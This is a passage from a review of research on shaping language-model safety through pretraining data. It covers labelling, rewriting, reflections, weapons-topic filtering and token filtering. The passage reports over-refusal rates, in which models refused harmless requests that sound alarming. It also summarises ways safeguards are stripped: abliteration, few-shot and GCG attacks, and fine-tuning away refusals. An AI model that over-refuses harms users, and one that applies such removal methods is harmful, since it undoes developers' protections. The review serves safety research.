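The average toxicity score of generated text was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with conditional training. Filtering also worked well, ranking first or second on every task, but on personal data and Python style it reduced general ability more than any other method. Ability was measured by how closely a model's predictions matched those of a much larger one. The two regression methods barely improved behaviour and made the models less able. Unlikelihood training made the model very hard to prompt into producing toxic text but very inaccurate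 at predicting the last word of a passage, a test on which conditional training slightly beat ordinary training. On programming problems, every method did worse than ordinary training, except that filtering matched it when the model had a hundred attempts at each problem.

The same programs that labelled the training text also graded the results, so a model could score well by learning the programs' mistakes. In another test, a stronger language model wrote prompts over ten rounds to provoke unwanted output. Conditional training kept most of its advantage on toxicity and personal data, but its scores were still getting worse in the tenth round.

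Another experiment tested whether labels work as well when they are introduced late in training. Ordinary models trained on the first 50% or 90% of the text without labels, then on the rest with labels. On personal data, the final score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels in the second half and 0.0023 with labels in the last tenth. The attacker needed ten rounds to get the model with labels throughout to the level that a late-labelled model reached after one. A model that gets labels late also gets fewer of them, so the comparison can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount.

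### Rewriting, refusals and tags

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combined labelling with rewriting, on models of 1.7 billion parameters. Two classifiers scored each document's harm from 0 (safe) to 5, and the team used the higher score because they preferred false alarms to missed harmful text.

Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, turned documents with scores from 1 to 3 into lessons, podcasts or conversations that explain what is sensitive about the subject. One original was a web page with a souvenir postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains that lynching was a painful part of history connected to racism. Rewriting is meant to keep the facts, but neither Duluth nor 1920 appears in the published excerpt of this dialogue.

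The team turned documents with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and gets a polite refusal with a reason. It then had these dialogues rewritten as articles about the moral question involved. Finally, the team inserted a tag, the marker for unsafe text that Sam and colleagues later reused, at 5% of the positions in harmful passages. Rates of 3% and 10% worked less well. The search procedure that relies on the tag discards the riskiest half of the candidate continuations at each step and takes much more computation than ordinary generation.

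The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. For base models, it was 44% after ordinary pre-training and 11% after safety pre-training. Post-training that included safety examples then made all the models look similarly safe. Fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems unrelated to safety, brought the difference back. The ordinary model's attack success rate nearly quadrupled, to 38.8%.

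| Pre-training text | Attack success after mathematics fine-tuning | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only documents with score 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| The same, plus rewritten documents | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% | not given |
| The same, plus moral articles | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| The same, plus tags | about 8% | not given |

The moral articles brought the smallest gain of any step in Maini and colleagues' figures, at 5.1 percentage points, compared with 10.2 for rewriting and 8.5 for refusals, yet Maini and colleagues say the articles brought the largest. The gains also depend on the order of the steps, since each step started from a safer model than the one before.

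The benchmark average hardly changes in any row. The team warns that training only on safe text risks a significant loss of factual knowledge, but the model trained this way lost 0.1 points. The tests could easily miss a loss in models of this size, since all four models with published scores got below 29% on MMLU, which is close to guessing.

Tags worked much better when introduced in pre-training than afterwards. Introducing them only in post-training led to an attack success rate of about 30% after the mathematics fine-tuning, compared with 8% when pre-training included them.

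### What other teams found in the same models

O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of the models from *Safety Pretraining* in an appendix to *Deep Ignorance*. One was pre-trained on unfiltered text and the other on text with the toxic and harmful parts removed, and both had then been post-trained. The researchers did not test the model trained with tags.

The filtered model was only slightly better than the unfiltered one at resisting fine-tuning on harmful examples. It was substantially worse at resisting few-shot attacks, in which the prompt contains several harmful requests with compliant answers and the model continues the pattern. Both models held up fairly well against automatically optimised prompts. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful requests, worked on both. The team sees these results as support for its view that deleting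 harmful text can't provide lasting safeguards against a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests, but cautions against extending them to large models.

The finished model, trained with the whole recipe, did better against attacks but often refused harmless requests that sound alarming. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) found that it refused 33.2% of such requests, while the paper's own models of the same size refused between 13.6% and 17.2%. Maini and colleagues had reported no such problem on 300 requests of this kind.

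Most of the excess refusals seem to come from post-training. When Minder and colleagues applied their own post-training to the base model, it refused 17.3% of the harmless requests. But attacks on it succeeded more often, so some of the safety that people might credit to the pre-training data also came from post-training.

### When to introduce the changed text

Sam and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Safety Pretraining*, used the same rewritten documents, refusals and tags to test when to introduce them. They started adding this text after 0%, 20% or 60% of pre-training, or never added it, and the best starting point depended on how they then used the model.

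| Use of the model | Safest starting point |
|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary generation | 20% or 60% |
| After post-training, ordinary generation | 20% or 60% |
| After further training on mathematics, ordinary generation | 20% |
| Any of these, with the tag search | 0% |
| Under attack by GCG, ordinary generation | No clear difference |
| Under attack by GCG, with the tag search | 20% or 60% |

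The tag search probably works better when tags are introduced early in training, because it relies on the model's estimate of how likely the tag is, and a model that has seen the tag throughout training has had more training in estimating this. In support of this explanation, simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in the models that had seen tags from the beginning.

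Models with an early start were no less helpful in ordinary use. They answered slightly more of a set of harmless requests than models with a late start. With the tag search, they refused slightly more, but a larger share of their answers were helpful.

The benefit of a delay in ordinary generation is harder to explain. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may learn safety lessons more deeply once it has a general grasp of language. They respond to the objection that a later start also means less changed text by pointing out that safety does not rise steadily with the amount of changed text. But the same pattern would appear if an intermediate amount were best and timing had no effect.

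Average benchmark scores varied little, but scores on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, differed widely. The model trained with changed text from the start scored 12.7%, while the model trained only on safe documents scored 6.0%. This gap seems to fit the loss of facts that *Safety Pretraining* warned about, although in that earlier work the safe-only model scored 34.6% on TriviaQA, close to the unfiltered model's 35.2%, and adding rewritten documents lowered the score further, to 33.0%. The two studies used nearly the same materials but got different results, so it is still unclear whether rewriting preserves facts that deletion loses.

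### Adding a comment to the document

Minder and colleagues left the harmful text unchanged and inserted comments. They wrote a "constitution" of 35 articles on matters such as honesty, dignity and the use of power. A language model then read the beginning of each document and wrote a short first-person reflection on it, citing the relevant articles. After the sentence about Eastmarch, it might write that the sentence condemns a whole town for no reason and that a tenant deserves to be judged individually. A special marker introduces each reflection and, later, the assistant's answers in conversation. This is meant to teach the model being trained the assistant's character long before post-training assigns it that role.

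The reflections averaged 53 tokens and appeared in about 10% of the documents. Half of the annotated text was all the text that a classifier had scored 3 or above, and the other half was a random selection of safer text. The model could not use a reflection when predicting the rest of the document, so it learned the original text just as it would have without the reflection.

The team trained models of 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. One model trained on ordinary text and another on text with the harmful documents filtered out. The others trained on text that included reflections throughout pre-training, only in mid-training, or in both stages. All the models then had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations written to match the character in the reflections.

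One test asked the models to choose between four actions, only one of which fits the constitution. In one question, someone has to get households to join a composting scheme and can enrol them automatically, give them a present first, shame them with their neighbours' example or simply show them the figures. The correct choice is to show them the figures. Another test used dilemmas involving AI systems, such as whether to report fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug. The team found that only 42.8% of the risk labels in this second test were clearly correct, and used only those.

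Models with reflections throughout pre-training did best on both tests. On the dilemmas, they chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model, while reflections in mid-training alone brought no improvement. The advantage over the ordinary model was only about 2 points in a smaller trial with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. The larger gain at the larger scale is encouraging, but there were only two trials, and they differed in both model size and amount of training text. The scores come from the probabilities the models gave to the listed answers, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they write freely.

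To check that the values came from pre-training, the team removed every conversation that cited certain articles from post-training. The model with early reflections still cited those articles 21% as often as before, while the ordinary model never cited them. However, the improvement on the dilemmas depended on post-training conversations that matched the character in the reflections.

All the models with reflections resisted attacks better than both the ordinary and the filtered model, but here reflections in mid-training were enough. Further training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened this resistance. The success rate of plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%.

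This result is much less hopeful than the one in *Safety Pretraining*, where the effect survived further training on mathematics. An important difference is that the earlier recipe put explicit refusals into the pre-training text, while the reflections are mostly commentary. The further training also differed, and nobody has yet given both kinds of model the same test.

General ability stayed about the same, apart from a small drop in the larger models given reflections in mid-training. The main drawback was the compute needed to write the reflections. This took about 13,000 hours on Nvidia GH200 chips, roughly twice the 6,300 hours needed to pre-train a 3-billion-parameter model. The ratio would be much lower for a large developer, because the compute needed for writing depends on the amount of text, not on the size of the model trained on it. For a model a hundred times larger, trained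 on the same text, writing the reflections would add roughly 2% to the pre-training compute.

*Beyond Safe Data* proposes a simpler version that inserts short verdicts into the training text at regular intervals, each on the safety of the preceding passage. It doesn't use these verdicts to build up a character.

### Most "severe" documents were harmless

Minder and colleagues used a classifier from *Safety Pretraining* to find harmful documents. They then had Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model, re-score 975 documents with the top score of 5. Claude also gave 2.7% of them a 5, and rated 61% benign. Typical false alarms were domain ownership records, search-engine spam, source code and chemical safety data sheets. The classifier's scores of 4 and 3 also tended to be too high. Claude lowered 98% of the 4s and 85% of the 3s.

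Only 3 of 1,000 documents that the classifier scored 3 or 4 deserved a higher score. But the team checked only documents that the classifier had flagged, so it is unknown how many harmful ones it missed.

The harm done by wrongly flagging a harmless document depends on what the developer does with flagged documents. Adding an unnecessary reflection wastes about 50 tokens, whereas deleting the document loses all of its content. Rewriting every top-scoring document as a refusal may turn a chemical safety sheet into an example of refusing to discuss chemicals, which could make a model overcautious.

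The audit also casts some doubt on the results of *Safety Pretraining*. Maini and colleagues scored a different collection and combined a related classifier with a language model, so the audit's error rates may not apply. But their collection consisted largely of educational pages, where harmful text should be rarer still, which tends to lower precision. They knew that scorers can flag harmless text. One model they tried gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation exposure.

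### Does a model have to know bad text to avoid it?

Most of this work relies on the argument that a model needs to learn about harmful text to avoid producing it. The main evidence comes from *Safety Pretraining*, where the model trained only on safe data gave harmful answers 43.8% of the time, against 38.8% for the unfiltered model. The safe-only model in the timing study was also the least safe base model, and when O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered model, it was easier to mislead with examples than the unfiltered one.

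These three results are not independent, because the first two come from overlapping teams using the same classifier and much of the same text, and the third comes from attacks on the first team's models. None of the experiments included a model trained after removing the same number of documents at random. A rule that keeps only documents scoring 0 would have deleted 22.6% of the documents in the collection that Minder and colleagues used, and most of those were probably harmless. The safe-only models may have done worse partly because filtering removed ordinary text about crime, medicine or war.

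In contrast, Korbak and colleagues found that filtered models were among the best behaved, even under attack. The results probably differ because Korbak and colleagues measured how often a model writes toxic text, while Maini and colleagues measured whether it goes along with harmful requests. A model that has seen few insults will write few, but it has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it. Longpre and colleagues likewise found that filtering made models less likely to write toxic text but worse at recognising it. The argument for labelling or rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it is therefore much stronger when the goal is refusing harmful requests than when it is avoiding toxic text.

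A model may not need to train on harmful text even to learn to refuse. The *Safety Pretraining* model with an attack success rate of 20.0% was trained on safe documents, rewritten ones, refusals and moral articles. The training data included the original harmful documents only when the tags were added. Explanations of why harmful behaviour is wrong apparently helped more than examples of it.

One of the smaller runs in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* gives the best evidence that the original harmful documents matter. The model saw both these documents and the reflections on them, but was trained to predict only the reflections. This removed most of the reflections' benefit on the constitution test, where the model did about as well as the ordinary one, though its resistance to attacks still improved slightly. Learning to write the harmful text therefore seems to help a model acquire the values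 in the reflections, at least in this single run at 1.7 billion parameters. Together with the gain that Li and colleagues got from adding 4chan posts, this makes the argument for keeping harmful text plausible for propensities, but far from settled.

### What a labelled collection still teaches

One objection to labelling harmful text is that the model still learns it. In conditional training, the model learns what follows the bad marker as well as what follows the good one. A company that runs the model on its own computers can start every prompt with the good marker, but anyone with a copy of the model can start with the bad one or leave out the tag search.

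Labels may even make a model easier to misuse. Minder and colleagues tried abliteration, which finds and removes the direction in a model's internal activity most closely associated with refusal. All their models became easy to attack, and those with reflections lost the most resistance. One explanation they offer is that better training makes a model's internal representation of harmful behaviour more distinct, and so easier for an attacker to find and exploit. If so, the clean separation between safe and harmful text that Sam and colleagues found in their early-tagged models would help attackers as well as developers.

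The values in the constitution were harder to remove. After abliteration, the models with early reflections still did better than the others on the constitution test and the dilemmas. But these tests are multiple-choice, and a model can choose an honest action over fraud in them and still explain how to commit fraud when asked.

For rudeness or bias, a developer might reasonably accept this risk, since nearly any model can be made rude with effort and the knowledge involved is commonplace. This reasoning doesn't extend to technical knowledge such as a laboratory protocol, which stays in the training data even if the developer tags it or adds a reflection on its dangers. Rewriting doesn't solve the problem either, because the rewriting model has instructions to preserve the facts, which are the harmful part of a document about how to make a virus more infectious.

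## Removing documents about weapons

To keep a model from learning dangerous facts at all, a developer has to delete the documents that teach them. Two studies published in August 2025 tested this. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, deleted text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Deep Ignorance* tested the removal of text related to biological weapons. Most of its researchers came from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Both teams trained models from scratch with and without a filter and measured the effect with questions from the same public test, WMDP.

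### The WMDP test

WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Experts wrote its questions to cover knowledge that is close to weapons work but harmless enough to publish. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses gets 25%. The biology part has 1,273 questions on subjects such as viral genetics, laboratory techniques and the history of bioterrorism. One is about why historians find it hard to tell a natural epidemic from a deliberate attack.

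A high score is weak evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon, because building one also takes planning, troubleshooting and practical skill. A low score is stronger evidence that it could not, because a model that lacks the background facts is unlikely to help much with the rest unless it can look them up.

### How Anthropic chose a classifier

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared several kinds of classifier for finding CBRN text.

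| Classifier | How it judges a document | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | A small language model, trained on labelled examples, classifies it | Moderate |
| Prompted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet checks it against written rules | High |
| Holdout loss | The program compares how well an ordinary model and a model specialised in harmful text predict it | High |
| FastText | A simple program looks at its words and pairs of words | Very low |
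| Named entities | A program measures how densely it mentions names from a list | Lowest |

The holdout method relies on models predicting familiar material well. If the specialised model predicts a document much better than the ordinary model does, the document probably resembles the harmful text.

The team had no labelled collection of dangerous documents to test the classifiers on, so it had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write one. A version of the model without refusal training answered WMDP questions to produce the harmful documents, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU to produce the harmless ones. The team then gave every classifier except the list of names an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

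F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A perfect classifier scores 1, and the score falls if either precision or recall is low. The prompted classifier scored highest at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned one at 0.94. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole training collection would have cost too much, so the team used the fine-tuned classifier. They also tried adding the list of names as a parallel way of flagging documents, and the prompted classifier as a second step.

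The team compared filters by training pairs of models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. It drew the filtered text from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of documents. Adding the list of names made no consistent difference. Adding the prompted classifier, which had the highest F1 score, made the filter useless, and the resulting models did slightly *better* on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered text.

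Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ too much from the answers Claude wrote for the test. They also think harm may be hard to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn the finer distinctions from examples. F1 may be part of the problem too, because it weights precision and recall equally, and recall matters more for a safety filter. If the second step could only clear documents that the first had flagged, it would have raised precision but lowered recall. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* was an effective filter on its own, even though its F1 scores on two test sets were only 0.73 and 0.61 because roughly half of what it flagged was harmless.

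### What a one-third reduction amounts to

With the fine-tuned classifier alone, at the threshold the team selected, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. As guessing gets 25%, the share of the above-chance accuracy that remained was

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67.

The reported reduction of one third is a share of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, which was only 8.7 points. The filtered model gave about three more wrong answers per hundred questions than the unfiltered one. Because the lead was so small, the unfiltered model had little relevant knowledge to lose, and small errors in either score change the ratio a lot. Chen and colleagues give a margin of 0.4 points for each score. If both scores were off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction would be 25% or 41%.

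The drop is several times the margin of error, so it is unlikely to be pure chance. But the team tried a range of thresholds and highlighted one that did well on the tests used to measure the drop, which tends to make a result look better than it would on new questions.

The filter did not significantly reduce any of the useful abilities the team measured: performance on MMLU, on its chemistry and biology questions, in mathematics, and in predicting prose and code. The mathematics results were noisy, rising at some thresholds and falling at others. Chemistry and biology scores fell most when the filter was too aggressive. The team did not test whether further training would restore the lost knowledge, but recommended doing so in future work.

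### The keyword list and the second classifier

The filter in *Deep Ignorance* starts with the list of 6,178 terms. O'Brien and colleagues made the list by having Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, extract scientific terms from 15,231 papers on the target topics and check that each term was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if papers on the target topics accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in a labelled set of biology papers. A random sample of 100 terms from the list still includes general ones such as "bioinformatics", "vertebrate cells" and "coronaviruses", which helps explain the list's low precision.

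The optional second stage is ModernBERT-Large, a small model that the team trained as a classifier on about 198,000 documents. Most of the labelled papers were in the formal style of journals, so the team had a language model rewrite some of them as lectures, articles and exams. The classifier scores a long document in chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk scores above a threshold, which was 0.0105 (about 1%) in the main experiments. Even with this very cautious threshold, it cleared nearly half of the mid-training documents that the list had flagged, cutting the share removed from 9.36% to 4.96%.

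The documents that the classifier still removed included a news report on oil prices during the Covid pandemic, an encyclopaedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering. One way to keep more of this text is to remove only the offending tokens, as in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*.

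Running both stages on all the training text took 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training the model, and about half of that was used to write example documents for the classifier. This figure understates the computing resources needed in practice, because the filtering run occupied 80 H100 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours. That is 18% of the roughly 15,600 chip-hours the team estimates for training one model. Presumably the chips ran far below full speed for much of that time. For a larger model trained on the same text, that percentage would be much smaller.

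### What the filtered models knew

The team trained models with four combinations of the list and the classifier, and compared them with an unfiltered model.

| Pre-training filter | Mid-training filter | WMDP biology, options visible | WMDP biology, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| List | List | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
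| List | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| List and classifier | List | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

In the version with hidden options, the team fed the model each answer separately and counted the one with the highest length-adjusted probability as its choice. All four filters brought this score to within two percentage points of the 25% expected from guessing. With the options visible, the filtered models scored clearly above 25%, but well below the unfiltered model.

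The table gives little reason to prefer one filter over another. The visible-options version has 868 questions, so each score has a typical error of about 1.6 points from chance alone. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models is much larger than that, but most gaps between filters are not. The second classifier therefore did little harm here, unlike in Anthropic's experiment, probably because the team set it to clear only documents it scored as almost certainly harmless.

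MMLU scores fell by 0.1 to 1.8 points. The apparent gains in the last column come mostly from one noisy test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. Without that test, the unfiltered model averages 59.0% and the filtered models average between 58.3% and 59.2%. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering caused no apparent net loss outside biology. Their evidence on biology is less complete, because their measure of harmless biology covers school and college questions but leaves out MMLU's virology questions, which overlap with what WMDP tests. The filtered models may well be worse at answering a medical student's questions about viruses.

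### How much of the score is knowledge

To find questions that give away their answers, O'Brien and colleagues had three models choose from the answer options alone. Each model was right between 50% and 55% of the time. All three were right on 405 questions, nearly a third of the total, and removing these left the 868 used in the table. The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model got 73.3% of the removed questions right and 43.2% of the rest.

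Some of the removed questions probably do test knowledge. One is about an enzyme in influenza viruses, and only one of its options describes how such viruses reproduce, so anyone who knows how they reproduce can choose correctly without reading the question. Filtering the pre-training data also lowered the score on the removed questions from 73.3% to 56.8% or 49.1%, depending on the filter, which suggests that answering them requires some biology.

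The choice of questions strongly affects how effective the filter seems. In the model filtered with the list in pre-training and with both stages in mid-training, filtering reduced above-chance accuracy, by Anthropic's calculation, by 42% on the full set of biology questions, 50% on the 868 harder ones and 84% with the options hidden. The 42% comes from the question set closest to Anthropic's test, and is not much larger than the one-third reduction Anthropic found.

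Chen and colleagues don't describe any correction for questions whose answer options contain clues to the right answer. If such clues account for some of their unfiltered model's 8.7 points above chance, the filter removed more than a third of the model's actual knowledge, because filtering can't remove the clues. Correcting for them could make Anthropic's result look better.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the filtered model did badly because the filter had removed examples of multiple-choice biology tests, leaving the model unfamiliar with the format. They trained both the filtered and unfiltered models further on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents, with biological risk material removed. Both models gained about two points on WMDP, so the gap between them remained.

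These results all come from models with modest knowledge. The team stopped training at 550 billion tokens, when the unfiltered model had passed 50% on the full biology test. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model of similar size trained on far more text, scored 72%. A model that learns more from its training text may also learn more from the documents a filter misses, so the same filter could work less well for a stronger model.

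### Resistance to further training

*Deep Ignorance* is of interest mainly because of open-weight models, whose parameters are openly released. Developers can't stop anyone from training these models further, and a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, usually remove the safeguards added in post-training.

O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on text about the target topics for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models' WMDP scores rose, but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's. Circuit breaking, a post-training method, initially worked about as well as filtering, but stopped working after a small amount of this training. Even training on harmless, unrelated text undid circuit breaking, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores.

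O'Brien and colleagues distinguish resistance from robustness. They don't expect a filtered model to withstand unlimited training on high-quality dangerous data, and hope only to deter people who have little of it. For scale, 300 million tokens is about one for every 1,800 in the original training. They acknowledge that this is not very much and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They think good data would be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000 to make. But they say nobody understands how the effort of assembling dangerous data relates to how well it works. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, further training on the withheld data left no measurable gap.

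The filtered models' resistance to training on the topic doesn't prove that they lack the information. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that an unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model can be made slower to train on the topic than a filtered one without changing what it knows or how it behaves. The finding covers only particular runs with limited training, and it doesn't affect the evidence from the filtered models' lower scores before any attack.

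Developers can probably do more during pre-training than filter the data. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the training data and, at intervals during pre-training, trained the model to predict such text *badly*. To predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, the resulting billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much further training on such papers as a model with filtering alone. Stronger suppression made the model worse at predicting the text it was supposed to learn, but this trade-off improved as models grew. The experiment measured prediction of ordinary medical papers, so it is not yet clear how well the method would work against knowledge of weapons.

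### Facts supplied in the prompt

In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, filtering removed facts about the topic but left most of the models' general ability to understand a scientific text. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt.

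This weakness matters more as models increasingly search the web themselves. O'Brien and colleagues respond that anyone who can give a model a search tool could also search without the model, so the model adds little. That seems right for a fact anyone can find in one search. It is less convincing for a task that involves finding, understanding and combining many papers, because a beginner may not know what to look for.

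Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it do badly on these questions even when the prompt included the abstract. But none of the defences worked against an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text.

For a developer that keeps its model on its own servers, the model's ability to use facts supplied after training could even be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a developer could train on filtered data and then connect the model to a database of sensitive biology for approved users only. A vaccine researcher would get useful answers, while someone who got past the public version's safeguards would be using a model that lacked the information. This only works if the developer can control what other information the public version can access.

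### Training on false biology

A model with false beliefs about a topic might be even harder to teach than one with no knowledge of it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite papers on the target topics in two ways. In the first, Claude changed names, numbers and technical terms so that the text would still look plausible to a non-expert. In the second, it filled the text with irrelevant school biology. The instructions for the second version included an example that turned the anthrax bacterium into "a nuclear, cellular, acidic, mitochondrial virus".

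Mixing these documents into mid-training gave models little protection beyond what filtering alone provided. The models were slightly slower to learn the real facts in further training, by the multiple-choice measure, but were otherwise no better protected. Their WMDP scores often rose.

False text can't teach correct facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the increase occurred instead because the documents made the models more familiar with biological language, and so better at picking up clues in the test. They also think that the falsehoods were too inconsistent for the models to learn as facts. Claude rewrote each document separately, so one might describe a virus as spreading through water and another describe it as spreading through insects. A model trained on both would learn which words appear near the virus's name without learning either claim. Anthropic had earlier taught models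 specific false beliefs with synthetic documents, so training on false documents may still work if they agree with one another.

### Whether filtering works for every kind of harm

O'Brien and colleagues proposed the distinction between knowledge and propensities to explain why their filtering worked, even though deleting harmful text in general had sometimes made models easier to attack. For knowledge, they also cite Lee and colleagues, who trained models of up to 500 million parameters to imitate other models on filtered data. Lee and colleagues also found that suppressed capabilities were hard to restore.

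O'Brien and colleagues tested the propensity side of the explanation by using their attacks on two *Safety Pretraining* models, and the results support it. But they don't prove that the type of target made the difference, because those models also differed from the *Deep Ignorance* ones in size, training text and filter. The team also measured success differently, using the number of biology questions answered correctly for the *Deep Ignorance* models and the rate of compliance with harmful requests for the *Safety Pretraining* ones. A filtered model could agree to help with a weapon but get the science wrong, which would count as a success for the filter on the first measure and a failure on the second. A more direct test would apply a knowledge filter and a behaviour filter to the same base text and measure both outcomes in every model.

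The distinction implies that a developer shouldn't expect a weapons filter to make a model more cautious. *Deep Ignorance* didn't test this, because its models had no conversational post-training and so had no real tendency to refuse or comply.

### What developers have disclosed

Developers of released models have published much less than these two teams. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that most leading developers use basic data filtering for safety, but what they disclose is usually too vague to judge the effect. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the lack of detail to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits over training text.

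The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI removed certain harmful chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) data when pre-training its open-weight gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o, an earlier model, and also gave several biology-related datasets about half their normal weight.

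To estimate the effect of filtering, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, another OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been filtered in the same way. They trained both models to stop refusing, so that refusals would not hide the models' abilities. They expected o4-mini to be better at biology, but the two scored about the same. Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering brought no easy gains in safety. They also see a possible benefit, that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

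Critics can cite this result against filtering in large models, but it is weak evidence about deletion. Halving a dataset only gives it less weight in training, and a model trained on 25 mentions of a fact instead of 50 will probably still learn it. The CBRN filter did delete text, but the comparison was designed around the halved datasets, and Wallace and colleagues don't report a version of gpt-oss trained without that filter. The two models could also differ in many other ways. The result does suggest that a developer who wants a model not to know something will have to do more than reduce the amount of text about it.

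Other disclosures contain even less. The introduction to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes the pre-training data as "a general purpose data corpus". It lists three safeguards: training on examples of refusals, a fixed prompt that reminds the model of the safety policy, and filters on users' inputs. A reader can't tell from this whether xAI removed any weapons-related text.

The most recent example is Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters that the company Reflection trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes no pre-training filter that targets biology, and Beam outscored human experts on two biology tests. On the text-only questions of a practical virology test, where an answer counts only if it selects every correct statement and no others, Beam scored 52% and experts scored 21.1%. On a molecular biology test, Beam scored 48.5%,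 compared with a reference score of 33% for experts.

Reflection rates Beam's effect on biological risk as limited because comparable open models already exist and several score higher on these tests. That argument may well be correct for a single release, but every later developer can repeat it about earlier models. It also makes filtering look less worthwhile for each company, since an attacker who finds that one model lacks knowledge of virology can download another.

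## Removing words and phrases inside documents

A filter that keeps or deletes whole documents can discard a lot of harmless text to remove a little unwanted text. If a report on a football match contains one sentence about how a doctor treated a player, a developer who wants a model to know no medicine has to delete the whole report or leave that sentence in. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tested a filter that removes individual tokens and keeps the rest of the document.

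Stray phrases matter because models learn from them. OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 on English documents, but it picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in them (Radford et al., 2019).

Rathi and Radford used a classifier to label medical tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. By its count, only about 23% of the documents had no medical tokens, 37% were more than one-tenth medical, and the remaining 40% were about other things but contained a little medical text. A second classifier, which judged whole documents, flagged 18% of the documents as medical, but only half the tokens in the flagged documents were medical. Deleting these documents would remove as much other text as medical text, and would leave the medical phrases scattered through the rest of the collection.

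### Masking and removal

Suppose a match report contains the sentence "Play stopped while a doctor gave the goalkeeper adrenaline for an allergic reaction, and the match ended in a draw." A token filter might flag the words "adrenaline for an allergic reaction".

With loss masking, the sentence stays as it is, but the model gets no training in predicting the flagged words. It still reads them when it predicts "and the match ended in a draw". If *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the tokens of a document, and *m*ᵢ is 1 for a flagged token and 0 for any other, training minimises

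−Σ (1 − *m*ᵢ) × log *P*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs over all *n* tokens. Ordinary pre-training is the same formula with every *m*ᵢ set to 0.

Token removal also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder. In a document about a match, for example, placeholders might replace the words for what a doctor gave the goalkeeper, while the rest of the training text, including the fact that the match ended in a draw, stays the same.

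Masking keeps the text coherent, but the model can still learn something about adrenaline from how the word helps it predict later ones. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) gives some idea of how much this learning matters. In one experiment, the researchers planted wrong words in the training text and masked the loss on exactly those words. Masking undid none of the damage, because the model still read the wrong words when predicting the rest.

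### How to label tokens cheaply

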